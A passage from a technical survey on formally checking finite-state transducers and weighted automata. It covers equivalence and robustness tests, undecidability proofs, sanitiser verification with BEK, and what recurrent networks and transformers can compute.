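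The same test can compare two functional transducers. We first check that they accept the same inputs, and then combine them as alternative branches of one machine. They agree on every input if and only if the combined machine is functional. The second step takes polynomial time. Comparing the sets of accepted inputs is also quick if the machines read their inputs deterministically, but it can take exponential time if they don't. If the transducers aren't functional, no algorithm can decide in general whether they are equivalent.

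An equivalence test is especially useful for simplifying a grammar. If weights don't matter, an engineer who thinks a state is redundant can delete it and use the test to prove that every input still has the same reading. *On Shuffling and Splitting Automata* (2024) adapts the test to automata that split one string into two interleaved parts.

### How much probability goes to errors

For some properties, rare violations are acceptable. For example, a machine that reads the digits of a number aloud might stop with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise read one more digit, which it misreads with probability 0.001. The number can have any length, so we can't find the total probability of a misreading by listing every case and adding up the probabilities.

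To find the probability of an error-free reading, we keep only the transitions that read a digit correctly. This leaves one state with a loop of weight 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995 and a final weight of 0.5. An error-free path goes round the loop some number of times and then stops, so the total is

0.5 × (1 + 0.4995 + 0.4995² + …) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.4995) ≈ 0.9990.

The machine therefore misreads at least one digit with a probability of about 0.0010.

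The same calculation works with any number of states. Let M be the matrix whose entry in row p and column q is the total weight of the permitted transitions from state p to state q. Let λ be the row of initial weights and ρ the column of final weights. The matrix Mᵏ contains the total weights of all paths with k transitions, so the permitted paths have the total weight

λ (I + M + M² + …) ρ = λ (I − M)⁻¹ ρ,

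where I is the identity matrix, provided that the sum converges. The column d = (I − M)⁻¹ ρ contains the backward weights. Its entry d(q) is the total weight of all permitted ways to finish from state q, and it equals ρ(q) plus the sum of M(q, r) × d(r) over all states r.

Suppose we can tolerate one misread digit per number but not two. The audit then needs one state for "no errors so far" and another for "one error". From the one-error state, the backward weight is the same 0.5 / 0.5005 ≈ 0.9990 as before. From the no-error state, the machine can stop, read another digit correctly, or make its one permitted error, which has probability 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005. Its backward weight is

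(0.5 + 0.0005 × 0.9990) / 0.5005 ≈ 0.999999,

so the machine misreads two or more digits about once in a million numbers.

Backward weights can also be used to calculate how the machine behaves when it makes no errors. Mohri describes weight pushing, which multiplies each transition's weight by the backward weight of the state it leads to and divides it by that of the state it leaves. Each final weight is divided by the backward weight of its state. In the digit reader with one state, the loop keeps its weight of 0.4995 and the final weight rises from 0.5 to 0.5005. The two weights now add up to 1 and are the probabilities of continuing and stopping in an error-free reading. Stopping is slightly more likely than before because longer numbers allow more chances for error.

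If we keep the forbidden paths instead and use the tropical semiring, the same algorithm finds the path with the lowest penalty, which is the most likely way for the machine to break the rule. In the probability semiring, the acceptor that describes the property has to be deterministic, because otherwise it may accept the same string along two paths and the calculation would count that string twice.

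The general algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states and stores a number for every pair of states, which would be about 181 billion numbers for Yath's Khmer classifier. If the machine has no loops, linear time is enough. If the loops involve only small groups of states, the algorithm can treat each group separately. Mohri recommends an approximate method for very large machines.

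The answer is exact for the weights in the machine, but those weights may be wrong. The figure of 0.9990 holds for numbers found in practice only if the misreading rate is 0.001, errors are independent, and the numbers have the assumed lengths. Taking the inputs from a neural language model would be more realistic, but then there is generally no finite matrix to invert. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) estimate the sum by sampling in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*.

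### Checking the code that protects web pages

Web security offers a good test of these methods on real software. A web page that displays text from strangers must prevent the browser from running any of it as a program. Functions called sanitisers do this by removing or rewriting dangerous characters, for example turning "<" into "&lt;". They are usually short, but programmers often get them wrong. *Fast and Precise Sanitizer Analysis with BEK* (Hooimeijer, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) introduces a small programming language, BEK, whose programs compile into transducers that an algorithm can check.

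Ordinary transducers would be too large for this because Unicode has so many characters, 47,057 of which can form part of a word. BEK uses symbolic transducers, in which one transition can carry a condition such as "any letter or digit" and can compute its output from the character it reads. A constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a formula, checks whether two conditions can hold at once. *Symbolic Finite State Transducers* (Veanes, Hooimeijer and colleagues, 2012) shows that algorithms can still compose such machines, check whether they are functional and decide whether two functional ones are equivalent.

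With only composition and equivalence, we can check several properties that matter for security. A sanitiser T is idempotent if applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so we compare T ∘ T with T. Two sanitisers commute if their order doesn't matter, so we compare T₁ ∘ T₂ with T₂ ∘ T₁. Large web applications often apply the same sanitiser twice or apply several in different orders, which can make them vulnerable. In one Google framework, certain attacks succeed if the JavaScript sanitiser runs before the HTML one, but not if it runs after.

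Hooimeijer and colleagues compared seven versions of a standard sanitiser called HTMLEncode. Four came from internal sources, and freelance programmers wrote the other three from a description in English. None was idempotent, because each turns "&" into "&amp;", which contains another "&" that a second pass would rewrite. Four of the seven were equivalent to one another, and each of the other three differed from all the rest. The program made the whole comparison in less than a minute, and for every pair that differed it produced a character that the two versions treated differently, such as a hyphen or a single quotation mark.

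Only 12 of the 42 ordered pairs of distinct versions (28.6%) commuted. These are exactly the pairs among the four equivalent versions, which must commute because they compute the same function. So the order of application mattered for every pair of versions that compute different functions.

Hooimeijer and colleagues also computed preimages of known attack strings to see whether any input could make a sanitiser produce one. All seven versions blocked every attack meant for the body of a page. But six versions blocked only 93.5% of the attacks hidden in an HTML attribute, such as the address of a link, while one blocked them all. HTMLEncode isn't meant for text that becomes a web address, though programmers sometimes use it there by mistake.

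BEK could express 17 of the 21 filters in Internet Explorer 8, while the other four had to store an unlimited number of characters. Among the 136 pairs of translated filters, only one pair could change the same input, and both filters in that pair changed it in the same way, so the order of the filters didn't matter. The largest of the 17 had 25 states, and checking the whole set took less than two seconds.

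These results are theorems about the BEK programs, which were translated by hand from the real code. Hooimeijer and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about Internet Explorer holds only if they extracted the filters correctly. Translating the seven versions of HTMLEncode took about three days, far longer than checking them. Programmers can avoid hand translation by writing the sanitiser in BEK and compiling it into JavaScript or C#, but then they have to trust the compiler.

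### How far a small change can spread

Inputs often contain typing errors, so an auditor may want to know how much a small change in the input can change the output. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, call a functional transducer f K-robust if

d(f(s), f(t)) ≤ K × d(s, t)

for all inputs s and t that are a finite distance apart. The test for sequential functions in Muscholl and Puppis has the same form, but there the distance ignores only the longest common beginning. Here we can count the positions in which two strings of equal length differ.

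Henzinger and colleagues give an example of a transducer that turns "aaaa" into "aaaa" but "baaa" into "bbbb", and treats longer strings the same way. Changing one letter of the input can therefore change every letter of the output, however long the string is, so the transducer isn't K-robust for any K.

An algorithm can check whether a machine is K-robust if the machine is deterministic and writes exactly one symbol for each symbol it reads. The algorithm runs two copies of the machine on two different inputs. At each step, it adds K if the input symbols differ and subtracts 1 if the output symbols differ. The machine is K-robust unless some pair of inputs gives a negative total, and standard shortest-path methods can find such a pair in polynomial time. In the example with K = 3, the first letters of "aaaa" and "baaa" give 3 − 1 = 2, and each of the other three gives −1. The total is −1,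 so the machine is not 3-robust.

The method extends to functional transducers whose output never runs more than a fixed distance ahead of or behind the input. Without that condition, no algorithm can decide K-robustness in general, even for deterministic machines.

Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri avoid this limit in *Robustness Analysis of String Transducers* by considering only input changes up to a maximum size. Their construction resembles the currency audit. One automaton accepts pairs of inputs exactly δ apart, a double machine runs the transducer on both inputs, and another automaton accepts pairs of outputs more than Kδ apart. If the combined machine accepts nothing for any δ up to the maximum, the transducer is robust. Otherwise, any pair it accepts is a counterexample.

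This works for every functional transducer and also handles inserted and deleted characters, which are common in typing errors. But the automaton it uses can grow steeply with the number of edits. For an alphabet of σ symbols and inputs that are δ edits apart, Samanta and colleagues bound the automaton's size by a multiple of (δσ)^(4δ). With 26 letters, this expression is about 457,000 for one edit and about 53 trillion for two.

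A normaliser that reads every input as "five pounds" is perfectly robust but not correct. A good normaliser has to change its output a lot in response to some small input changes. For example, adding an 8 to the end of 34,567 moves or changes almost every word of its name. The auditor therefore has to decide which input changes should have small effects, such as doubling a space, and limit the robustness check to those.

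### Machines that a program can check but nobody can read

A browser filter with 25 states is easy enough to read, but Mohri mentions automata with several hundred million states or transitions. A fair objection is that nobody can understand such a machine by looking at it, just as nobody can understand a neural network by looking at its parameters.

These checks don't require anyone to read the transducer itself. In the currency audit, a person only has to understand the two acceptors that define the property. Each has two states, and both would stay the same even if the normaliser had a million. A program then checks the normaliser against them and returns a short, readable counterexample if the property fails.

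People can also read the rules from which a compiler builds the transducer, but readable rules can still be wrong, like the faulty rule for "one" in Li and Sproat's grammar. An equivalence test against an independently written grammar could have exposed the fault, because the test finds differences without anyone having to guess where they are.

The objection is stronger for the choice of properties, because somebody who can read a whole machine may notice a mistake that nobody thought to look for. The chosen properties can also have gaps. For example, the currency audit forbids the word "euros", so it would not catch a normaliser that read "£1" as "one euro".

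## Which questions about transducers have no algorithm, or only an impractical one?

The equivalence test works only if both transducers are functional, and many useful grammars are not. The toy normaliser, for example, allows both "two milliamperes" and "two milliamps" for "2 mA". For transducers in general, equivalence is undecidable: no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of machines. Griffiths proved this in 1968, in *The unsolvability of the Equivalence Problem for Λ-Free nondeterministic generalized machines*. Λ-free machines write at least one symbol at every step, so ruling out steps that write nothing doesn't make the problem decidable.

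### Why no program can compare every pair of transducers

The usual proof starts from a puzzle that Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. We have a finite set of tiles, each with one string on the top and another on the bottom, and we can use each tile as often as we like. The puzzle is to lay one or more tiles in a row so that the tops and the bottoms spell the same string. Bollig and Zeitoun (2015), in *Weighted Automata*, give an example with two tiles. Tile A has 101 on top and 1 below, and tile B has 1 on top and 01110 below. The row ABA is a solution because the tops and the bottoms both spell 1011101. Some sets of tiles have no solution, and no algorithm can decide for every set whether it has one.

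Bollig and Zeitoun turn any set of tiles into a transducer that reads a row of tile names and writes a string of 0s and 1s. It has two branches. The top branch can write any string except the one the tops spell, and the bottom branch can write any string except the one the bottoms spell. Neither branch needs to store the whole string, because it can write the correct symbols up to some point, then one wrong symbol, then anything. It can also stop early or continue past the end of the correct string.

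For the row A, the tops spell 101 and the bottoms spell 1. The bottom branch can write 101 and the top branch can write 1, so between them they can write every string. For the row ABA, the tops and bottoms both spell 1011101. Neither branch can write that string, so the transducer doesn't allow the pair. In general, the transducer allows every pair unless the tiles have a solution. If an algorithm could tell whether it is equivalent to a one-state transducer that allows everything, that algorithm would also solve Post's puzzle.

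A program can still search for a difference by trying longer and longer pairs of strings, and if two transducers differ, it will eventually find one. But if it has found nothing after a year, the transducers may be equivalent or may differ only on longer pairs.

The problem remains undecidable even when the output alphabet has only one letter, so an output is only a count. Muscholl and Puppis present a proof of this by Oscar Ibarra, in which the input is a row of tiles followed by a proposed solution u. The transducer has to detect that u is wrong at some tile, but it can't store how far into u that tile's string should begin, so it uses the length of its output to check the position. It writes one mark for each top symbol before the chosen tile, skips part of u without writing, and then writes one mark for each remaining symbol of u. The number of marks equals the length of u only if it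 skipped the right amount.

These proofs use transducers with no fixed limit on the number of outputs per input. If no input has more than k outputs, for some fixed k, equivalence is decidable in at most exponential time. The toy normaliser never gives more than two outputs for an input, so we can compare it with a rival. A grammar for whole sentences is harder to compare, because a sentence with ten measurements like "2 mA" has 1,024 readings, and one with more measurements has more. An engineer can often avoid the problem by comparing only the parts of two grammars that handle single expressions. If those parts are equivalent and both grammars combine them in the same way, the whole grammars are equivalent.

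Muscholl and Puppis also describe a stricter equivalence, under which two transducers must produce each output symbol from the same input position. This version is decidable even for nondeterministic two-way transducers. However, it counts two normalisers as different if one writes "pounds" when it reads the pound sign and the other waits for the digit.

### Intersections, complements and what an auditor can't specify

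Intersections and complements of regular languages are always regular, but those of rational relations may not be rational.

The intersection of two transducers' relations cannot always be defined by a transducer. Suppose the inputs consist of some opening brackets followed by some closing brackets. One transducer writes a stroke for each opening bracket and ignores the closing ones, while another does the reverse. Both allow the same input-output pair only if the input has equally many brackets of each kind. If a transducer could define this intersection, erasing its output labels would leave a finite acceptor for "()", "(())", "((()))" and so on, which is impossible because a finite acceptor cannot keep an unlimited count.

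As a consequence, the complement of a transducer's relation may be one that no transducer can represent. A pair belongs to both of two relations exactly when it lies outside the union of their complements. We can always form a union by making two transducers alternative branches of one machine, so if we could also always form complements, we could always form intersections.

No algorithm can decide whether the intersection of two transducers is empty. Given a set of tiles from the Post correspondence problem, one transducer can read a row of tiles and write the strings on their top halves, while another reads the same row and writes the strings on their bottom halves. The two outputs match for some row exactly when the tiles have a solution. Both transducers are functional and need only a couple of states. So although we can decide whether two functional transducers agree on every input,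 we can't decide whether they agree on at least one.

An auditor therefore can't always review an update by building a machine for "everything that the new grammar allows and the old one doesn't", though that would be a natural approach. An auditor also can't always check a component against a specification that relates each output to its input. The currency audit avoided this problem by using separate acceptors for the inputs and the outputs, since we can always intersect and complement acceptors.

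Harju, Hoogeboom and Kleijn (1994), in *Identities and transductions*, show that an algorithm can decide whether a transducer ever changes its input, but not whether it always allows the input to stay unchanged. If a specification is an arbitrary transducer, therefore, no algorithm can check in every case whether even a component that only copies its input meets it.

We can avoid this by restricting the specification. If it is functional, or allows at most k outputs per input, we can compare it with a component of the same kind. Muscholl and Puppis mention another useful class, the automatic relations, whose machines alternate between reading one symbol and writing one until either string ends. Automatic relations are closed under union, intersection and complement, and their equivalence is decidable. According to *Decision Problems for Subclasses of Rational Relations over Finite and Infinite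 Words* (2019), equivalence is also decidable for deterministic rational relations, as long as the strings are finite.

### Equivalence of weighted acceptors depends on the semiring

Equivalence of nondeterministic weighted automata is undecidable in the tropical semiring but decidable for rational numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication, which include the probabilities in most models. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved the rational case decidable in 1961, and Wen-Guey Tzeng later found a simple algorithm for it.

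To see how the algorithm works, suppose acceptor A has one state. It reads another digit with weight 0.5 or stops with weight 0.5. Acceptor B has two states and alternates between them, with the same weights. We record the total weight in each of the three states after every digit, starting with A's state:

- before any digit: (1, 1, 0)
- after one digit: (0.5, 0, 0.5)
- after two digits: (0.25, 0.25, 0).

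The last row is a quarter of the first, so every later row is a multiple of one of the first two. To compare the acceptors, we multiply each row by the final weights, with a minus sign for B. The first row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Every later row must also give 0, so A and B agree on numbers of any length.

With n states in total, each row has n entries, so at most n rows can be linearly independent. The algorithm explores strings in order of length and abandons a string when its row is a linear combination of earlier rows. Bollig and Zeitoun give a running time proportional to the alphabet size times n⁴. For two machines with as many states as Yath's Khmer classifier, n⁴ is about 5 × 10²³, so a general-purpose version would be too slow to use on them.

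The method requires subtraction, which the tropical semiring lacks, since nothing can undo taking a minimum. Daniel Krob proved in 1994 that tropical equivalence is undecidable. Bollig and Zeitoun present a later proof by Thomas Colcombet, based on programs with two counters. Such a program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, or test whether a counter is zero, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary one halts.

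A string can record a run of the program, with each counter value written as a block of letters. Colcombet's acceptor gives a string weight 0 if it correctly records a run that halts, and a negative weight otherwise. Suppose a counter should go up by 1, and the record shows a block of k letters followed by a block of m. One path through the acceptor has weight k + 1 − m and another has weight m − k − 1. The string's weight is the minimum over all paths. If the record is right, both of these weights are 0. If the counter goes from 3 to 5, they are −1 and 1, so the minimum is negative. Other paths give negative weights to strings with other kinds of mistake.

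The program therefore runs forever exactly when every string has a weight of −1 or less, that is, when capping the string weights at −1 changes none of them. An equivalence algorithm could check this by comparing the acceptor with its capped version, so it would solve the halting problem. Equivalence is no easier to decide when weights are ordinary, nonnegative penalties, because we can add the same number to every transition in both acceptors until no weight is negative.

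The same use of the minimum turns any question of the form "is A never above B?" into a question about equivalence. Mazowiecki's *Automata and sequences* points out that, in the tropical semiring, the two questions are therefore either both decidable or both undecidable. Over the rationals, equivalence is decidable but the comparison is not.

Fixed limits can be easier to check. The universality problem asks whether every string stays within a given limit, such as a penalty of 5. *What's decidable about weighted automata?*, by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, says Krob's work implies that this is decidable if the weights are non-negative whole numbers, but not if they can be negative. When no weight is negative, a program can record the lowest penalty so far for each state and treat everything above 5 as the same, because a penalty never falls once it has passed the limit. This method fails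 with negative weights, since later steps may bring a penalty of 1,000 back within the limit.

### Removing nondeterminism

Equivalence is decidable for deterministic tropical acceptors, which are also faster to run because they follow only one path. Every unweighted acceptor has a deterministic equivalent, but some tropical acceptors have none. In the 1990s, Mohri asked whether an algorithm can decide if a given tropical acceptor has one.

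The standard example gives each string of a's and b's a penalty equal to its number of a's or its number of b's, whichever is smaller. It has one state that adds 1 to the penalty for each "a" and another that adds 1 for each "b". A deterministic version could keep a running total of the smaller penalty and store only the difference between the two in its state. After "aa", the total would be 0 and the difference 2, and after "aab", both would be 1. But the difference can grow without limit, so the machine would need infinitely many states. It can't discard large differences either. After 1,000 a's, the path that counts a's has a penalty of 1,000 and the other path has a penalty of 0, but if 1,001 b's follow, the path that counts a's has the lower penalty.

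In general, a tropical acceptor has a deterministic equivalent exactly when there is some bound B such that a path more than B behind the best one can never become the best. Deciding whether such a bound exists is difficult.

In March 2025, Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald proved in *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* that an algorithm can decide whether a min-plus weighted acceptor has a deterministic equivalent. Finding an equivalent when one exists was already easy, because a program can list all deterministic acceptors and compare each one with the given acceptor. Showing that none exists requires evidence that the gaps exceed every bound. One way to look for that evidence is to take a string with a large gap and repeat part of it to widen the gap, but the repetition may also open up a lower-weight path that closes it.

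Their solution adds special letters to the alphabet, each of which stands for a stretch of input repeated any number of times. These letters can be nested. If an acceptor has no deterministic equivalent, one finite word in this larger alphabet represents an unlimited series of widening gaps. A program can search for such a word and for a deterministic equivalent at the same time, and one search must succeed. The proof put no limit on how long that might take.

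*A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, February 2026) shows how to calculate a maximum for B from the acceptor itself, so a program only has to check whether any larger gap exists. The bound is in the sixth level of the fast-growing hierarchy, a scale whose third level already includes towers of exponentials as tall as the input is long. The problem is only known to be PSPACE-hard, so a much faster algorithm may exist. For acceptors with a one-letter alphabet, *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata over the Tropical Semiring* (Almagor, Jecker and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete, which is far more manageable.

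Engineers can already use algorithms that work for restricted classes of acceptors. Mohri's original method handles acceptors with at most one accepting path per string, and later methods allow the number of paths to grow polynomially with the string's length.

If one path isn't enough, we might want to know how many are. A cost register automaton has deterministic states and a few registers that hold running penalties. Two registers are enough for the example with a's and b's, because one can count a's while the other counts b's. An acceptor has a deterministic equivalent exactly when one register is enough, which is now known to be decidable. But *Unambiguisability and Register Minimisation of Min-Plus Models* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine with seven registers has an equivalent with six. Over the rationals, register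 minimisation is decidable.

### Error rates and rankings over all inputs

We can find the digit reader's overall error rate by solving linear equations, but this doesn't identify its worst input. A probabilistic automaton reads a string and moves between states at random, with the probabilities for each state and symbol adding up to 1. The weight of a string is the probability that the automaton ends in a final state after reading it. If the final states stand for errors, this is the error rate on that input.

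An auditor might want to know whether any input has an error rate above 1%, but no algorithm can decide this for every automaton. Bollig and Zeitoun show that the same is true of every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses Post's tiles again. A two-state automaton can store a string of 0s and 1s as a probability p. Reading 0 changes p to p/2, and reading 1 changes it to (1 + p)/2. Starting from p = 0, the string 101 gives 1/2, then 1/4, then 5/8. Two different strings give different probabilities if both begin with 1, and a simple recoding of the tiles makes every string begin with 1.

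Let t be the probability that encodes the tops of a row of tiles, and b the probability that encodes the bottoms. An automaton can toss a fair coin and accept with probability t on heads and 1 − b on tails. Its overall acceptance probability is q = (t + 1 − b)/2, which is exactly 1/2 if and only if the tops and bottoms match. To turn this equality test into a threshold test, a second automaton can run the first one twice and accept only if the first run succeeds and the second fails. It accepts with probability q(1 − q), which reaches 1/4 only when q is 1/2. Deciding whether any row reaches 1/4 would therefore solve the puzzle. A further step extends the result to probabilities strictly above a threshold.

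The problem is much easier when the threshold is zero. We can decide whether an error is possible by ignoring the probabilities and searching for a path to a final state.

No algorithm can decide in general whether a weighted transducer ever ranks a forbidden output first. Suppose a transducer writes "euros" if a probabilistic automaton ends in a final state and "pounds" if it doesn't. It ranks "euros" first whenever the automaton's probability of ending in a final state is above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide in general whether any input exceeds that threshold. Krob's theorem gives the same result for tropical penalties. For a proof that covers every input, it is therefore much safer to remove a forbidden output from the transducer than to give it a low probability.

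Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues (2018) note in *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* that containment is also undecidable. So no algorithm can decide, for every pair of models, whether the new model's error rate is at most the old model's on every input.

In the table, "yes" means that an algorithm exists for every machine of that kind, however slow it may be.

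| Question | Unweighted acceptors | Functional transducers | Unweighted transducers in general | Acceptors with rational weights | Acceptors with tropical weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the machine allow anything at all? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Are two machines equivalent? | yes | yes | no | yes | no, but yes if both are deterministic |
| Do both allow some string or pair (with the same weight)? | yes | no | no | no | no |
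| Does one allow only what the other allows (or never exceed its weight)? | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Does every string stay within a given limit? | – | – | – | no | only if no weight is negative |
| Does the machine have a deterministic equivalent? | always | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Finding the most probable string

All these questions become decidable if the strings have a maximum length, because a program can check every string. Checking them all is rarely practical, since there are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 lower-case letters. Even for a single input, finding the most probable output can take far too long.

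For a fixed input, the possible outputs form a weighted acceptor whose probabilities add up to at most 1. A program can find the most probable output by extending the most promising partial outputs until the unexplored probability is smaller than the probability of the best complete output found so far. This search always finishes eventually, but no fast algorithm is known for the problem. Because it is NP-hard, a fast algorithm for it would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

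We can prove this with satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. Suppose we have n yes-or-no choices and m conditions, each of which requires at least one of three choices to have a particular value. We want to know whether some set of choices meets all the conditions. We build an acceptor with one branch per condition and choose a branch at random. The branch writes n random bits, one for each choice, and its state records only its position and whether its own condition has been met. After the n bits, the branch stops if its condition has been met and otherwise writes one more random bit.

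A string of n bits then has probability

(number of conditions it meets) / (m × 2ⁿ).

A string's probability equals 1/2ⁿ if the string meets every condition, and all other strings, including those with an extra bit, have lower probabilities. So if some set of choices meets all the conditions, the most probable string encodes such a set. With 60 choices and 250 conditions, the acceptor has about 30,000 states, but there are more than 10¹⁸ candidate strings.

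The most probable path is easy to find, but it doesn't identify the most probable string here, because all the paths that write exactly n bits have the same probability. The difficulty comes from adding up the probabilities of the paths that write the same string. In a deterministic acceptor, each string has only one path, so the best path gives the best string. An acceptor without loops can always be determinised, but the result may be exponentially larger, so practical systems usually use the best path instead, as in the Viterbi approximation.

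## What can recurrent networks and transformers compute that a transducer cannot?

A program can check a transducer exactly because it can list the transducer's states and transitions. A neural network has a finite set of states only if its numbers have limited precision, and the best-known theorem about what neural networks can compute assumes unlimited precision.

### Recurrent networks with unlimited and limited precision

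A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current symbol, much as an acceptor follows a transition. If there is no limit on how many digits a number can have, a single number can store the whole input. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, describe a unit that multiplies its value by a constant and then adds a code for each new symbol. With a constant of 10 and the codes 1 for "a", 2 for "b" and 3 for "c", the string "cab" becomes 312.

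In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag used this kind of encoding to prove that a recurrent network with 886 units can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Their network stores the input, then runs for as long as the computation takes. But Chen and colleagues point out that the networks in language software stop as soon as the input ends. Those networks also use fixed-size numbers. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) calculate that one such encoding can fit only about 15 symbols in a 32-bit number.

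A simple recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite-state machine. If it has 512 units and each holds a 32-bit number, it has at most 2^16,384 (about 10^4,932) hidden states. The theorems about finite-state machines apply to it, but they don't help an auditor, because no computer could list the states.

Even with so many states, such a network can fail to copy its input, which a transducer with one state can do for strings of any length. In the basic encoder-decoder design, the decoder has to produce the whole output from the encoder's last hidden state alone. There are more strings of 3,486 letters than there are hidden states, so two of those strings must lead to the same hidden state and, unless decoding is random, to the same output. The network therefore can't copy both correctly.

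### How an LSTM counts

In 2018, many people regarded two improved kinds of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), as almost equivalent. Weiss and colleagues showed that only the LSTM can easily count. Each of its units has a memory cell c, which it updates by the rule

c ← f × c + i × u.

The network computes f and i, which lie between 0 and 1, and u, which lies between −1 and 1, from the hidden state and the current symbol. If f and i are both 1, the cell goes up by 1 when u is 1 and down by 1 when u is −1. If f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value. A GRU instead uses the rule

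h ← z × h + (1 − z) × u,

where z is between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, so the result never leaves that range.

An LSTM can count, which allows it to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's. No acceptor can do this for every n. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, on examples up to n = 100. The LSTM worked up to n = 256 and then began to accept strings with one "b" too many, because the amount it added for each "a" differed slightly from the amount it subtracted for each "b". If a network adds 0.99 and subtracts 0.98, for example, its count is off by 1 after 100 of each letter. The GRU made the same mistake from n = 39, well within its training range.

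Strictly speaking, a real LSTM is a finite-state machine too, because its numbers have finite precision. For example, a 32-bit floating-point number that goes up in steps of 1 stops increasing at about 16.8 million. But for strings of realistic length, a machine with counters describes the LSTM's behaviour much better than an enormous list of states does.

### Attention and the classes of string functions

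A transformer, the kind of network behind most large language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. It updates all positions together, in a fixed number of layers, instead of passing a hidden state from one symbol to the next. An operation called attention gives each position information from the others by scoring them and taking a weighted average of their numbers.

Standard attention gives every position some weight, which makes proofs difficult, so theorists often study simpler versions. Unique-hard attention gives all the weight to a single position with the highest score. Average-hard attention divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score.

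*Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) relates both versions to the hierarchy of string functions. Its proofs use variants of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do.

| Language | What a program can use | String functions it computes | Matching transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-RASP | letters, true/false values, and the first or last position that meets a condition | exactly the aperiodic rational functions | unique-hard attention, exactly |
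| B-RASP[pos] | also position numbers, which it can add, subtract and compare | all aperiodic regular functions and some others | average-hard attention can simulate it |
| S-RASP | also running totals | all aperiodic polyregular functions and some others | average-hard attention can simulate it |

In an aperiodic machine, repeating a block of input eventually stops changing the state, so the machine can't distinguish even from odd lengths in long runs of a's. The theorems cover transformer encoders, which compute all output positions at once, not language models that generate one symbol at a time.

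One B-RASP[pos] program reverses each segment between two markers, so that "/no/tea/" becomes "/on/aet/". For every position i, it computes

- left(i): the position of the nearest slash before i
- right(i): the position of the nearest slash after i
- source(i) = left(i) + (right(i) − i)
- output(i): a slash if the input has one at i, and otherwise the input letter at source(i).

| Position i | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
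|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | / | n | o | / | t | e | a | / |
| left(i) | – | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| right(i) | – | 3 | 3 | – | 7 | 7 | 7 | – |
| source(i) | – | 2 | 1 | – | 6 | 5 | 4 | – |
| Output | / | o | n | / | a | e | t | / |

In the last step, attention has to pick out a position by its number, q. The transformer can give each position j the score 2qj − j², which equals q² − (q − j)² and so is highest when j = q. To make the score easy to compute, Strobl and colleagues supply each position with its number and that number's square, both scaled down by the length of the text.

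The same few layers work for segments of any length, while no one-way transducer can do this.

Transformers can also compute functions outside the hierarchy. For example, a three-line program keeps the first half of a string and deletes the rest. The inputs whose first half consists only of a's don't form a regular language, because recognising them requires unbounded counting. Under a polyregular function, the preimage of a regular language is always regular, so this function isn't polyregular. An auditor tracing a set of outputs back to its inputs could therefore find that no finite acceptor describes those inputs.

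Transducers can compute some functions that some transformers can't. For example, a transducer with two states can read a string of bits and write, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. This function, called parity, is not aperiodic, so no transformer with unique-hard attention can compute it. A transformer with average-hard attention can compute it, because an S-RASP program can keep a running total of the 1s and look up whether that total is even.

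### Parity, state tracking and chain of thought

Training may fail to produce a transformer that computes parity even if one exists. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small four-layer transformers on parity. On eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256, the networks got just 49.7% to 59.1% of their 65,536 training examples right, little better than guessing.

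The same networks learned to tell whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, and some versions trained on strings of up to 32 bits still succeeded at 256 bits. Altabaa and colleagues think sensitivity best explains the difference. Changing any one bit always changes a string's parity but rarely changes which bit is in the majority. Earlier theoretical work had shown that for highly sensitive functions, good settings of a transformer's parameters are isolated points that training is unlikely to reach.

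Other finite-state tasks are probably beyond any transformer with a fixed number of layers. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game as an example of the hardest kind of state tracking, which means applying a sequence of actions to a starting state and working out the result. If a ball is under one of five cups and somebody swaps cups in pairs, a transducer with five states can follow the ball for any number of swaps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't, unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of circuits that most complexity theorists believe to be different, are the same. With four cups or fewer, a fixed number of layers can be enough.

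The difficulty arises because the number of layers stays fixed while the list of swaps grows. Transformers can express every regular language if the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input length. To combine 1,000 swaps, for example, they can merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds.

Chain of thought also removes the limit, because it lets a language model write down intermediate steps before its answer. In the shell game, the model can write the ball's position after each swap, so each step needs only the last position and the next swap. Altabaa and colleagues note that, with enough steps, a transformer can in theory simulate any computation. They tested five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, and none solved parity at the largest input size, 128. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved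 parity and most of the other tasks at that size.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

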